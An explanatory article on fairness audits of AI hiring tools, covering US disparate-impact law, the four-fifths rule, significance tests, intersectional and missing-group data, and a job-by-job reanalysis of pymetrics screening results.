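# Fairness audits of AI tools across protected groups, and their limits as ethics audits

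## What a fairness audit examines and what an ethics audit is for

A fairness audit examines how an AI tool's results affect different groups of people, usually groups that discrimination law protects, such as women or members of a racial minority. The auditor reports whether any group fares markedly worse than the rest. In an ethics audit, which is broader, the auditor judges the tool against values or principles, including ones that no law enforces. Auditors commonly conduct an ethics audit by running a fairness audit, but critics doubt that a fairness audit can serve as one.

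Hiring is the simplest case. Suppose an employer gets far more applications than its recruiters can read, so it buys a tool that scores each applicant from written answers and a recorded interview. Recruiters then look only at the top scorers. *Audits Under Resource, Data, and Access Constraints* (Cen, Karthik and colleagues, 2025) mentions HireVue, a company that has used AI to score video interviews. Before relying on the scores, the employer wants to know whether the tool treats groups alike. American discrimination law has long split that question in two.

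### Unequal treatment and unequal results

A protected characteristic is a trait on which the law forbids discrimination. Title VII of the US Civil Rights Act of 1964, which governs employment, lists race, colour, religion, sex and national origin. Other statutes add age and disability.

Disparate treatment occurs when a decision-maker intentionally treats someone differently because of a protected trait, as when an employer asks the vendor of a hiring tool to score women lower. Disparate impact occurs when a seemingly neutral practice disadvantages a protected group, regardless of intent. If the hiring tool rewards an unbroken work history, and women in the applicant pool have taken more career breaks, women will score lower on average even though nobody told the tool to consider sex.

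Lawyers who challenge automated decisions usually argue disparate impact because, as Cen and colleagues explain, it is hard to ascribe intent to a model. The boundary between disparate impact and disparate treatment is not quite settled. Some hold that a model that takes a protected characteristic as an input should face a disparate-treatment analysis, and a few people have asked whether the steps that "reasoning" models write out before they answer could count as evidence of intent.

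The idea of disparate impact goes back to the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971). Until 1965 the company openly discriminated at its Dan River power station in North Carolina, employing Black workers only in the Labor Department, where the best-paid jobs paid less than the worst-paid jobs in the other four departments. It dropped that restriction in 1965 but began requiring a high-school diploma for transfers out of Labor. On 2 July 1965, the day Title VII took effect, it also began requiring new employees outside Labor to pass two aptitude tests. It later let existing employees without a diploma qualify for a transfer by passing tests of general intelligence and mechanical comprehension. The pass marks were near the national median for high-school graduates, so about half of all graduates would have failed.

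These rules applied to everyone but affected Black and white people very differently. In the 1960 census, 34% of white men in North Carolina had finished high school, compared with 12% of Black men. The Court also cited a separate case in which 58% of white candidates and 6% of Black candidates passed a set of tests that included the same two.

The Court of Appeals had let the requirements stand because it found no discriminatory purpose behind them. The Supreme Court reversed, with no dissent. It was willing to believe that the company meant no harm, since the company paid two-thirds of the tuition for employees who wanted to finish high school. But good intentions did not rescue the requirements, because the Act also reaches practices that are "fair in form, but discriminatory in operation". (The name "disparate impact" came later, as the introduction to Teaching American History's *Griggs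 v. Duke Power Company* notes.)

Besides the gap in pass rates, the Court considered what the requirements were for. The company had adopted them because it thought they would generally improve the workforce, without meaningfully studying whether they predicted performance. Employees who had never finished high school or taken the tests were doing the same jobs satisfactorily and winning promotions. If the company had shown that its tests measured the ability to do the work, it could have kept them despite the gap in pass rates.

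So a disparate-impact claim involves both numbers and justification. Cen and colleagues describe the sequence US courts generally follow. The claimant shows a disparity, the employer answers that the practice serves a business necessity, and the claimant must then prove that a less discriminatory alternative would have served the same purpose. An impact-based fairness audit, which compares a tool's effects on groups with different protected characteristics, supplies evidence for the first step. Even a flawless audit of this kind would not show the employer in the example whether interview scores predict good work.

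### Who audits, and what they look at

In the broadest sense, an audit is an independent examination conducted to give an opinion on its subject. Mökander (2023), in *Auditing of AI*, dates the modern practice to 1844, when the British Parliament required company directors to issue audited accounts to their investors. The auditor needs a baseline set before the audit starts. For AI, this may be a technical specification, a legal requirement or a set of ethical principles, and the same tool can do well against one and badly against another.

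The auditor may be an employee of the firm, an assessor the firm hires, or an outsider, but independence matters in every case. In *Ethics-Based Auditing of Automated Decision-Making Systems*, Mökander, Morley and colleagues (2021) judge independence by whether the auditor operates outside the regular chain of command, which a special unit within a large company could in principle do. Firms usually commission audits to get or give reassurance, while academics and campaigners who test a system from outside often want to expose a harm. Mökander cites the objection that audits paid for by technology companies are not independent enough, and also the worry that outsiders can achieve little when the company is free to refuse access to its model and data.

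Audits also differ in what they examine. Ratti and Graves (2025), in *A Capability Approach to AI Ethics*, distinguish the functional level (what the system is for), the technical level (how its makers coded it and developed the model) and the impact level (how it affects people, and how severely). They add that the most comprehensive audit covers all three. For the hiring tool, auditors working at the functional level would ask why the employer wants to rank people by a recorded interview. At the technical level they would examine the code and the past hiring decisions from which the model learned, and at the impact level they would count who got through.

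A fairness audit of the kind described above is an impact audit, which can have good results even when the tool's purpose is doubtful. Mökander explains the difference with two questions from software engineering: did we build the system right, and did we build the right system? His example of the first is a woman with a competitive CV who could not find work because vetting software used by many recruiters had attached to her file the alleged offence of someone with the same name and postcode. Everyone concerned, including employers, would have gained from fixing the error. His example of the second is Clearview AI, a facial-recognition company that had collected billions of pictures from social media without asking the people in them. People were angry in 2020 about the whole undertaking, and a more accurate matching algorithm would not have addressed their objection.

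### From a legal doctrine to a formula

Many of the methods used in impact audits come from fair-ML, the research field that defines fairness as a mathematical measure and adjusts machine-learning models to score better on it. Someone has to choose a norm before calculating such a measure. *Algorithmic bias* (Fazelpour and Danks, 2021) defines bias, in its neutral sense, as systematic deviation from some norm, so the same predictions can be biased relative to a statistical norm but not a moral one, or the reverse.

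Some of the formulas used in fairness audits of AI tools are older than the field itself. Hutchinson and Mitchell (2018), in *50 Years of Test (Un)fairness*, show that the Civil Rights Act prompted a burst of mathematical work on the fairness of educational and employment tests, most of it between 1966 and 1976. A criterion that Nancy Cole proposed in 1973 is equivalent to one that machine-learning researchers introduced in 2016. The earlier work had largely stopped by the end of the 1970s, with several competing definitions and no agreed way to choose among them. In 2001, Cole called the results disappointing because nobody had found a statistic that could settle whether a test question was fair.

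When computer scientists returned to the subject, some started from the law. Feldman, Friedler and colleagues (2014), in *Certifying and removing disparate impact*, open with *Griggs* and then adapt a rule of thumb that the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission advocates. Under that rule, a group's selection rate calls for scrutiny if it falls below 80% of the rate for the most-selected group. In *Griggs* the ratio was far lower. *The Fairness Field Guide* (2022) divides the 6% pass rate by the 58% and gets 10.3%. In the formal version of the rule, a data set "has disparate impact" if the minority's rate of favourable outcomes is at most 80% of the majority's. This formula let Feldman and colleagues test a data set automatically and alter the data until no model trained on it should fail the test. Their paper acknowledges that the Supreme Court has resisted a "rigid mathematical formula"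 and that a disparate impact is not in itself illegal.

Later users of the formula have sometimes overlooked those caveats. In *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact*, Watkins, McKenna and Chen (2022) complain that "disparate impact" now refers to a body of law, a court's finding that someone has broken that law, and a ratio in a software package. They also point out that the ratio differs from the regulators' rule. Regulators compare each group with the group that does best, while the formula compares the minority with the majority, so it misdescribes any case in which a minority does best. In an audit report, "no disparate impact" may therefore mean only that the ratio was above 0.8.

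### Ethics-based auditing and its two goals

An ethics audit requires more than this. Mökander and Floridi (2021), in *Ethics-Based Auditing to Develop Trustworthy AI*, describe ethics-based auditing as a structured process for checking whether an entity's behaviour is consistent with relevant principles or norms. The audit concerns what an organisation ought to do beyond existing regulation, so a tool that breaks no law can still do badly. The auditor tries to identify the values a system already embodies and make them visible to the people in charge, rather than to codify ethics. Those people must still decide what to do about them.

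Ratti and Graves assign ethics audits two goals. The first is to make sure that an AI system accords with a set of ethical principles or values. The second is to stimulate discussion and awareness among its designers, so that they think about ethics while building it rather than only reacting to problems afterwards. In their view, internal audits serve this purpose best. Ethical reflection here means that the people responsible for a tool deliberate about which values it serves, whom it affects and whether they should build it that way at all.

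Unlike a financial audit, an ethics audit is meant to prompt reflection, and Mökander and colleagues give a reason. A recruiter who reads applications one at a time can pause over an unusual one and ask whether the usual standard makes sense for that person. Once an employer hands the decision to software, the standard is built in, and the daily work no longer includes those chances to reconsider it. People then have to deliberate when they design and deploy the system, or they may not do so at all. Mökander and Floridi nevertheless conclude that auditing should not replace continuous ethical reflection by individuals.

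The accordance goal has its own problems, which go back to principlism, the first form that AI ethics took. Principlism means applying a short list of general principles. AI ethicists borrowed it from medical ethics, and it spread fast. By 2019 more than 75 organisations had published guidelines, which Mökander and colleagues describe as converging on beneficence, non-maleficence (doing no harm), autonomy, justice and explicability. Few people would dispute these principles, but they are hard to apply in an audit, for example when an auditor tries to establish whether the hiring tool respects autonomy.

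Ratti and Graves see two obstacles. The principles are vague, so a company and its external auditor may understand autonomy differently and sincerely report different results. Even if they agreed on a meaning, it is unclear what they would have to find in a system such as a scoring model to show that the principle is there. Mökander and colleagues add that vagueness leaves room for abuse, since a firm could pick principles from several guidelines until it has a set that justifies what it was already doing. They also cite interviews in which software developers called ethics important in principle but remote from the problems they face in their daily work.

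Measuring outcomes by group avoided much of this difficulty. An auditor can count how many women and how many men the hiring tool passed, but cannot compute justice. Discrimination law had already supplied a list of groups and a rough threshold, and fair-ML supplied the formulas and free software. Two auditors who apply the same formula to the same records will report the same figure, and no one could promise such agreement about autonomy. These advantages help explain why Ratti and Graves count group measurement as one of the two dominant approaches to ethics-based auditing, alongside principlism. They grant that it can show that a tool accords with one principle, fairness, but they think it puts the goal of reflection at risk.

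Suppose the employer's auditor reports that no group fares markedly worse under the tool. The employer might take the report as evidence that the tool is lawful, that it is fair to applicants, or that its makers thought hard about what they were building. Each of these conclusions would need different evidence, and the auditor has only compared some rates.

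## How auditors calculate and test the impact ratio

The central calculation of a fairness audit is the impact ratio, which is the share of one group that got the good result divided by the share of another group that did. Most of the auditor's judgement goes into earlier steps, such as deciding who counts as an applicant, and into testing afterwards whether chance alone could have produced the ratio.

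### From raw records to a ratio

Suppose the hiring tool has assessed 1,000 applicants. It recommended 300 of the 600 in group A and 152 of the 400 in group B. A group's selection rate is the share of its members who get the favourable outcome:

$$s_g = \frac{\text{members of group } g \text{ who got the favourable outcome}}{\text{all members of group } g \text{ whom the tool assessed}}$$

The rates are 50% for group A and 38% for group B. The impact ratio is a group's selection rate divided by that of the most-selected group:

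$$r_g = \frac{s_g}{s_{\max}}$$

Group B's impact ratio is 0.38 / 0.50 = 0.76. The auditor flags it because it is below the 0.8 threshold in the regulators' four-fifths rule.

*Questions & Answers*, from the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) and other federal agencies, gives an example with four groups. The hiring rates are 60% for white applicants, 51% for Black applicants, 48% for Hispanic applicants and 45% for American Indian applicants. Dividing the last three rates by the white rate gives ratios of 0.85, 0.80 and 0.75. Only the 0.75 signals adverse impact, because a ratio of exactly 0.8 passes.

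The favourable outcome could be a recommendation by the tool, an interview or a job offer, and the ratio may differ at each stage. The agencies first look at the whole selection process for a job, and if it shows no adverse impact, they usually don't examine the separate steps. An auditor of an AI tool generally looks only at one step, the tool's output. The tool could therefore have a ratio of 0.76 at an employer whose final hires show no gap, if the recruiters who interviewed the recommended applicants preferred group B.

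The result also depends on whether the auditor counts successes or failures. The tool rejected 50% of group A and 62% of group B. Dividing the lower rejection rate by the higher gives 0.81, so an auditor who compared rejection rates using the same threshold would not have flagged the difference.

The auditor then needs a rule for who counts as an applicant. Under the agencies' guidance, the calculation excludes people who withdraw at any stage. If members of group B more often give up halfway through the recorded interview, the ratio will not reflect it. The agencies treat such discouragement separately, as something the employer may have to justify.

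The group categories usually come from government forms. US regulations require employers to keep selection records by sex and by five racial and ethnic groups, in line with the EEO-1, a report on workforce make-up. New York City's Local Law 144 audit rules for automated hiring tools also take their categories from the EEO-1. In July 2026 the EEOC (2026) proposed to stop requiring that report, so auditors in New York may end up using categories from a report that employers no longer have to file.

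### Why the threshold is 0.8

The 0.8 threshold comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which the EEOC and other agencies adopted on 25 August 1978. In the official text (EEOC, 2024), the agencies commit only to "generally" treating a lower ratio as evidence of adverse impact, and generally not treating a higher one as such. The Guidelines cover race, sex and ethnic groups but do not extend to the laws on age and disability, so an auditor who applies 0.8 to older applicants is using it outside the Guidelines' scope.

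In the EEOC guidance, the agencies call 0.8 a rule of thumb, "not intended as a legal definition", which they use to focus on serious gaps. They also say the rule does not permit up to 20% discrimination. A low ratio supports a first inference and a request for more information, but other evidence can prove discrimination whatever the ratio.

The agencies give examples of the four-fifths rule failing in both directions. In one, a ban on hiring people with an arrest record would disqualify 10% of Hispanic people and 4% of non-Hispanic white people nationwide. The selection rates are 90% and 96%, so the ratio is 0.94, which passes. The agencies would still find adverse impact, because the figures rest on a very large sample and the ban disqualifies Hispanic people two and a half times as often. In another, an employer picks three of 20 men and one of 10 women. The ratio is 0.67, which fails,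 but the agencies would not act on only four selections.

The agencies decided against relying on a significance test because, when an employer selects few people, such a test often fails to detect even a large real difference. They preferred a measure that was practical and easy to administer.

The EEOC's *Title VII and AI* (2023) discussed how the same requirements may apply to selection tools that use AI. The Guidelines may soon be rescinded. On 9 June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded that they are unlawful and unconstitutional because they encourage race-conscious decisions. The US Office of Personnel Management then removed references to them from federal personnel regulations. According to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*, the EEOC has sent a proposal to rescind them for White House review. The National Law Review reported that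 the commission's agenda projected final action in November 2026, to take effect in January 2027. If the Guidelines are rescinded, auditors could still calculate the ratio, but the 0.8 threshold would have much less official backing.

### Could chance explain the gap?

With a ratio of 0.76, the auditor wants to know whether a tool that treats the two groups alike could have produced it through the luck of who applied. A common check is the pooled two-proportion z-test, which Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, ran on recommendations from the hiring-software vendor pymetrics. The test starts from the assumption that both groups have the same underlying chance of a recommendation, and estimates that chance by the overall rate, $\hat p$:

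$$\hat p = \frac{s_A n_A + s_B n_B}{n_A + n_B}$$

$$z = \frac{s_A - s_B}{\sqrt{\hat p\,(1-\hat p)\left(\frac{1}{n_A}+\frac{1}{n_B}\right)}}$$

Here $n_A$ and $n_B$ are the numbers of applicants. The denominator of the second fraction is the standard error, roughly the size of gap that chance alone tends to produce, and $z$ is the observed gap divided by the standard error. By convention, a gap is statistically significant if $z$ is at least 1.96 or at most −1.96. When the underlying rates are equal, chance produces a gap that large in about 5% of samples.

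In the example, the tool recommended 452 of 1,000 people, so $\hat p$ is 0.452. The standard error is 0.032, and the gap of 0.12 is about 3.7 times that. Now suppose only a tenth as many people had applied, with nearly the same rates.

| | 1,000 applicants | 100 applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended in group A | 300 of 600 (50%) | 30 of 60 (50%) |
| Recommended in group B | 152 of 400 (38%) | 15 of 40 (37.5%) |
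| Impact ratio | 0.76 | 0.75 |
| z | 3.7 | 1.2 |
| Probability of a gap at least this large if the underlying rates are equal | about 0.02% | about 22% |
| 95% confidence interval for the underlying ratio | 0.66 to 0.88 | 0.47 to 1.20 |

The auditor may conclude from the first column that group B did much worse and that chance is not a plausible explanation, but cannot determine the cause from these numbers. The tool may reward something irrelevant to the job that group B tends to lack, or the applicants in the two groups may have differed in relevant experience.

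In the second column, the ratio is slightly worse and the evidence is much weaker. A gap that large would appear in more than one sample in five even if the tool treated the groups alike. If the tool had given one of group A's recommendations to someone in group B, the ratio would have been 0.83, and moving three would have made the rates equal. The auditor can report that the ratio is below 0.8 and that there is too little data to rule out chance, but cannot report that the tool is fair. The plausible values range from 0.47, a severe disparity, to 1.20, which would favor group B.

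In cases like this, the Guidelines allow the agencies to consider the procedure's results over a longer period or in similar circumstances elsewhere. A lower rate that persists can amount to adverse impact even if no single round of hiring would have shown it.

The gap among the 1,000 people the tool has already assessed is a fact, whatever the result of a test for chance. The test matters when the auditor treats those people as a sample of everyone the tool might assess and asks whether the gap would recur with other applicants.

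Auditors can also combine the ratio and the test in different ways. Bommasani and colleagues count adverse impact only where the ratio is below 0.8 and z is at least 1.96. The ban on arrest records, with a ratio of 0.94, would pass by that standard, although the agencies said they would flag it. "No adverse impact" in an audit report can therefore mean that the tool passed either standard.

### Tools that output scores

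Many tools give each applicant a score and leave the cut-off to the employer, so the auditor has no selections to count. New York City's rules use a scoring rate instead, the share of a group whose scores are above the median of the whole sample:

$$\text{scoring rate}_g = \frac{\text{members of } g \text{ who scored above the sample median}}{\text{all members of } g \text{ with a score}}$$

The median is the score that splits the sample in half, and a group's scoring rate is the share of its members who score above it. The auditor divides each group's scoring rate by the highest group's, as with selection rates. This method works on any scoring scale, a few extreme scores cannot distort it, and the auditor does not need to know the employer's cutoff score.

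However, the scoring rate depends only on whether each score is above the sample median. Suppose 500 people from each of two groups, A and B, apply, and 250 in each group score above the median. The scoring rates are equal, so the impact ratio is 1.0. But if the employer interviews only the top 100 scorers, 80 from group A and 20 from group B, the selection rates are 16% and 4%, and the ratio is 0.25. Groups can also have different scoring rates but equal selection rates among the top scorers.

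The ratio also depends on the mix of groups in the sample. Suppose group A's scores are spread evenly between 40 and 100 and group B's between 20 and 80. If the groups are the same size, the median is 60. Two-thirds of group A and one-third of group B score above it, so the ratio is 0.50. If group A makes up 90% of the sample, the median rises to 68 and the ratio falls to about 0.38, even though the tool scores people the same way as before.

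Coarse scales cause another problem. If a tool awards one to five stars and most people get three, the median is three, so only the minority with four or five stars are above it and count towards the scoring rate. An auditor who has the raw scores can avoid most of these problems by calculating selection rates at the cut-offs the employer uses.

### Small groups, overlapping groups and many tests

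An intersectional group consists of people who share more than one protected characteristic, such as Black women. Under the EEOC guidance, employers compare men with women, and racial and ethnic groups with one another, but need not compare intersectional groups. The agencies reasoned that a neutral procedure with no adverse impact on either sex or any race is unlikely to have an adverse impact on an intersectional group. They added that the apparent exclusion of such a group may still suggest discrimination.

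A tool can show no disparity by sex or by race alone and still show one for combinations of the two. Suppose 100 people apply from each of four groups, and the tool recommends 40 white men, 60 white women, 60 Black men and 40 Black women. Men and women both have a selection rate of 50%, as do Black and white applicants, so every single-trait ratio is 1.0. But the ratio for Black women is 0.67 (40% divided by 60%), with a z-score of 2.8, and white men have the same ratio and z-score. New York City's rules require auditors to calculate ratios for combinations of sex and race, so an auditor there would find this disparity.

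Splitting the sample makes the groups smaller, and one tiny group can change the impact ratios of all the others. If a group C of 10 people is added to the original 1,000 applicants and the tool recommends seven of them, group C has the highest selection rate, 70%, and the other groups are compared with it. Group A's ratio then falls from 1.0 to 0.71, and group B's from 0.76 to 0.54.

Auditors therefore set minimum group sizes. The agencies generally ask for calculations only for groups that make up at least 2% of the local labour force or of the applicants, and New York City lets an auditor leave out a category that makes up less than 2% of the data. A percentage is an odd safeguard against small numbers, because 2% of 400 applicants is eight people, too few to say much about, while 1% of a million applicants is 10,000 people, which is plenty. Bommasani and colleagues instead used a count,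 including a position for a given racial group only if at least 30 applicants had reported that race.

In *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes*, Ajarra and Basu (2026) instead summarise many groups by the largest difference in rates between any two of them. In the agencies' four-group case, that would be the 15 percentage points between white and American Indian applicants. This measure keeps the direction of the gap, so a reader can see which group gained. But it can depend on a tiny group, and it is not on the same scale as the impact ratio. For example, rates of 2% and 1% differ by one percentage point, but their ratio is 0.5.

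Testing more groups also increases the chance of a false alarm. New York City's categories include two sexes, seven racial and ethnic groups, and the 14 combinations of these. Comparing the best-performing group of each kind with the others takes 20 comparisons. If an auditor tests each comparison at the 5% level and the tool treats everybody alike, about one will be significant by chance. If the tests were independent, the probability of at least one false alarm would be 64%.

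The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, is to divide the 5% by the number of tests, but this makes real disparities very hard to find. The Benjamini–Hochberg correction is more lenient. The auditor ranks the $m$ p-values (the probabilities of seeing gaps at least this large by chance) from smallest to largest and finds the largest rank $k$ for which

$$p_{(k)} \le \frac{k}{m}\,\alpha$$

where $\alpha$ is the chosen level, usually 0.05. The auditor then flags that comparison and all those ranked before it. On average, no more than a share $\alpha$ of the flags should be false.

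Suppose five comparisons have p-values of 0.001, 0.012, 0.028, 0.041 and 0.200. The Benjamini–Hochberg limits for the five ranks are 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.05. The third p-value is the last one within its limit, so the auditor flags the first three comparisons. The auditor would flag four without a correction and only one with the Bonferroni correction. On the pymetrics data, the Benjamini–Hochberg correction cut the share of positions flagged for adverse impact on Black applicants from 17.6% to 10.6%. Some of the dropped flags probably arose by chance and others probably reflected real adverse impact, but an auditor cannot use the correction to determine which.

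### Tests built for audits

The z-test and the 0.8 threshold long predate AI audits, and statisticians have been working on tests better suited to them. Antonio Ferrara's doctoral thesis, *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026), presents a method that handles small groups differently from large ones. For large groups, it uses a Wald test, which, like the z-test, compares a gap with its standard error. For small groups, it uses Bayesian inference, which combines the data with a starting assumption to give a range of plausible gaps. The auditor can also calculate the smallest disparity the data could reveal for a group of a given size. Ferrara calls the range below this a "no-power zone".

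In the 100-applicant example, group B's recommendations would have had to fall from 15 to 12, an impact ratio of 0.60, for z to reach 1.96. A ratio of 0.65 or 0.70 would not have been statistically significant. Reporting this detectable limit shows readers that "not significant" meant very little.

For the larger sample, the z of 3.7 is strong evidence that the underlying rates are unequal, but not that the underlying ratio is below 0.8, since the interval in the table runs from 0.66 to 0.88. If the rates stayed the same, the auditor would need nearly 6,000 applicants before a one-sided test at the 5% level could rule out a ratio of 0.8 or higher. Showing that a tool breaches the threshold therefore takes far more data than showing that it favours one group.

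Tang, Xie and Zhu (2026), in *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing*, build their tests around this distinction. The auditor first fixes a tolerance $\epsilon_0$, the largest acceptable disparity, and then tests whether the true disparity $\epsilon_G$ exceeds it:

$$H_0: 0 \le \epsilon_G \le \epsilon_0 \qquad \text{against} \qquad H_1: \epsilon_G > \epsilon_0$$

One version of the test certifies violations by comparing how well the data fit the best-fitting disparity inside the tolerance with how well they fit the best-fitting disparity overall. In large samples, the probability of wrongly declaring a violation is at most the chosen significance level, and it shrinks towards zero when the true disparity is safely inside the tolerance. The test also gives a lower bound on the disparity. If the bound exceeds the tolerance, the auditor can certify a violation. If it is positive but within the tolerance,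 the auditor has shown that a disparity exists but not that it is too large, which is roughly the case for the 1,000 applicants.

The other version is a screening test, which Tang and colleagues deliberately make more sensitive near the tolerance, accepting more false alarms. An employer checking its own tool early on would probably want this one, while a regulator about to impose a penalty should want the certification test. The certification test also works with the Benjamini–Hochberg correction when an auditor checks several groups at once, but Tang and colleagues prove this only for groups that do not overlap, so the proof does not cover an audit that checks both women and Black women.

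Outside auditors face another constraint, because they may have to obtain results from the tool one query at a time. It would be tempting to calculate z after every batch and stop as soon as it passed 1.96, but each extra look is another opportunity for a false alarm. Pitsiorlas, Sourla and Kountouris (2026), in *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access*, propose a procedure with explicit stopping rules. The auditor submits cases in random order from a fixed pool and updates a running score after each:

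$$\Lambda_t = \log \frac{\text{best fit to the results so far with a gap above the tolerance}}{\text{best fit to the results so far with a gap within it}}$$

If the score rises above an upper boundary, the auditor stops and declares a violation. If it falls below a lower boundary, the auditor stops and declares compliance. Otherwise, the auditor keeps querying the tool until reaching the query limit. The boundaries are practical settings and do not guarantee exact error rates. In experiments on benchmark data sets, audits of tools whose gap was near the tolerance often reached no verdict within a realistic number of queries. Access to the tool's scores as well as its decisions could greatly reduce the number of queries needed to compare selection rates, though it helped little in those borderline cases.

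All these tests take the sample as given, and a firm that supplies its own sample can influence the result.

### When the records do not show who belongs to which group

Auditors often don't know every applicant's group, although the calculation described so far requires it. Employers mostly rely on a voluntary form on which applicants report their race and sex. In the pymetrics data, 59.8% of applicants had no self-reported race, and each employer had decided whether the vendor could ask.

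If the applicants who report their group are a random selection, the auditor just has a smaller sample, but if they are not, the impact ratio can be misleading. Suppose half of each group in the example of 1,000 applicants fills in the form. Group A's 300 respondents are typical, with 50% recommended. Group B's 200 respondents include 90 of the 152 people in the group whom the tool recommended, because stronger candidates felt safer answering. Group B's rate among respondents is therefore 45%, and the ratio is 0.90 instead of the 0.76 for all applicants, which hides much of the disparity. New York City requires the published results to include the number of people whose category is unknown, so readers can at least see how much data is missing.

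Under the Guidelines, if a US employer fails to keep the required data and employs fewer members of a group than the labour market would suggest, the agencies may infer adverse impact from that failure. DirectEmployers (2026), an employers' association, reported that in June 2026 the federal government renewed its approval for collecting applicants' data under the Guidelines until June 2029. However, federal contractors had to stop using the standard disability self-identification form by 21 September 2026, according to *US federal*, a summary by the law firm DLA Piper.

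When self-reports are missing, an auditor can try to infer race from names and addresses. The best-known method is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, which researchers at the RAND Corporation published in 2009 for studying disparities in health care. It combines census figures on the racial make-up of people with each surname and on where each racial group lives. For race $r$, surname $s$ and area $a$,

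$$P(r \mid s, a) = \frac{P(r \mid s)\,P(a \mid r)}{\sum_{r'} P(r' \mid s)\,P(a \mid r')}$$

For example, an applicant may have a surname whose bearers are 40% Black and 60% white, and live in a neighbourhood that contains three times as large a share of the country's Black population as of its white population. The weights are 0.4 × 3 = 1.2 for Black and 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 for white, so the probability that the applicant is Black rises from 40% to 1.2 / (1.2 + 0.6), or 67%. The auditor can then assign the applicant to the more likely group, or add 0.67 to the count of Black applicants and 0.33 to the count of white applicants.

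The formula assumes that, within a racial group, people's surnames are unrelated to where they live. That is doubtful for a category as broad as "Asian", since families with Vietnamese surnames and families with Indian surnames often settle in different places. The method also works poorly where groups share surnames and neighbourhoods, and it cannot identify sex, so auditors would have to use first names for that.

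Even errors unrelated to the tool's decisions can hide a disparity, because they mix the groups. Suppose the method misclassifies a quarter of each group, regardless of who got a recommendation. The auditor now counts 263 recommendations among 550 supposed members of group A and 189 among 450 supposed members of group B. The rates are 48% and 42%, so the ratio rises from 0.76 to 0.88 and z drops from 3.7 to 1.8. The tool now passes both the four-fifths rule and the significance test, though it would fail both on the true records.

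Errors can also exaggerate a gap. The method tends to count Black applicants in mostly white neighbourhoods as white. If the tool recommends those applicants more often than other Black applicants, leaving them out makes the Black selection rate look lower than it is. An auditor could estimate the errors by comparing inferred and self-reported race for applicants who reported their race, though they may differ from those who did not. New York City does not accept inferred categories in its required audits.

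The missing data reflects a conflict between auditing and privacy. An auditor cannot check for racial disparities without some information about race, yet applicants may reasonably hesitate to give it to a company that is deciding whether to hire them. European data-protection law treats racial origin and health as special categories that organisations may process only on limited grounds. One problem with inferring race is that it labels people who chose not to state it, possibly incorrectly.

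Employers can reduce the risk by keeping group data away from recruiters, and the Guidelines call for safeguards against improper use. A third party could hold the data and return only the rates. But rates for small groups can still reveal what happened to individuals. If an audit lists three Native American women with a selection rate of zero, anyone who knows that one of them applied can tell that the tool rejected her. The auditor can leave such small groups out of the published table, but then outsiders can't check how the tool treated them.

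## How pooled results can hide disparities in single jobs

The easiest way to deal with small samples is to combine them. A vendor whose tool screens applicants for hundreds of jobs can get plenty of data for any test this way, but the combined ratio may not describe any of the jobs.

Suppose 100 people from each of two groups apply for each of two jobs. For job 1, the tool selects 40 people from group A and 60 from group B. For job 2, it selects 60 from group A and 40 from group B. Overall, it selects 100 of 200 applicants from each group, so the impact ratio is 1.0. For each job separately, the ratio is 0.67, below the four-fifths threshold of 0.8. Group A applicants rejected for job 1 do not benefit when the tool selects other people for job 2.

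Pooling can also create a gap that exists in neither job. Suppose the tool selects 80% of applicants for one job and 20% for another, whatever their group. If 80 of group A's 100 applicants apply for the first job and 20 for the second, while group B's 100 applicants split 20 and 80, the pooled selection rates are 68% for A and 32% for B, a ratio of 0.47. A pooled ratio therefore reflects both how the tool treats each group and which jobs each group applies for.

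To find out how much pooling matters in practice, Bommasani and colleagues obtained records of about 4.2 million applications that pymetrics screened between December 2018 and December 2022. The applications came from about 3.4 million people and were for 1,746 positions at 156 employers, about half of which had annual revenues above $5 billion. Under the data agreement, pymetrics could remove confidential information from the paper before publication but could not veto the findings.

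### How pymetrics builds a model

Applicants screened by pymetrics play short online games meant to measure traits such as risk tolerance, processing speed and altruism. Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues describe in *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms* how the company turns the results into a model for a particular job.

An analyst first asks the employer what the job involves and how it judges performance. Then at least 50 employees who do the job well play the games, and their results become the positive examples. The comparison examples come from other players in the pymetrics database. A support vector machine, a standard classification method, finds a boundary between the two sets. An applicant's score therefore reflects how closely their play resembles that of the employer's current high performers.

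Before releasing a model, pymetrics tests it on a third set of players, typically more than 10,000 people who have reported their race and sex. The model does not use either as an input. A data scientist searches for the combination of game measurements that predicts best with the least disparity, and the model must have an impact ratio of at least 0.8 at two cut-offs. If no model passes, the data scientist may ask the employer to choose its example employees differently, or pymetrics may abandon the attempt.

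In the data that Bommasani and colleagues analysed, the model scored applicants from 0 to 1 and recommended those above 0.5. It recommended 58.2% of applicants to the average position. Employers decided how to use the recommendations. But the average position drew about 2,400 applications, too many for recruiters to read, so the researchers treat "do not recommend" as a rejection.

### What the job-by-job analysis found

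The results pass the four-fifths rule comfortably when pooled across all positions. Bommasani and colleagues then tested each position separately, counting a disparity only if the ratio was below 0.8 and the gap was still significant after the Benjamini–Hochberg correction.

| | Asian | Black | Hispanic | White |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled selection rate | 53.3% | 52.5% | 56.8% | 58.3% |
| Pooled impact ratio | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
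| Positions with enough applicants to test | 883 | 772 | 748 | 877 |
| Positions with adverse impact on the group | 47 (5.3%) | 82 (10.6%) | 6 (0.8%) | 4 (0.5%) |
| Share of the group's applications that went to those positions | 14.7% | 25.9% | 1.6% | 0.8% |
| Share of the group's applicants who applied to at least one of them | 18.5% | 30.7% | 2.0% | 1.1% |
| Extra recommendations needed to match the most-selected group | 29,320 | 11,513 | 647 | 1,519 |

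The 10.6% is a share of the 772 positions with enough Black applicants to test, not of all 1,746. Those 82 positions received 39,986 applications from Black applicants, or about 490 each, while the other testable positions cannot have averaged more than about 170. This helps explain why a tenth of the positions took in a quarter of the applications. It also partly reflects the method, since gaps are easier to detect in larger samples. (*Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026)*, a summary by the same researchers, gives 26% and 15% as shares of applicants, but in the paper they are shares of applications.)

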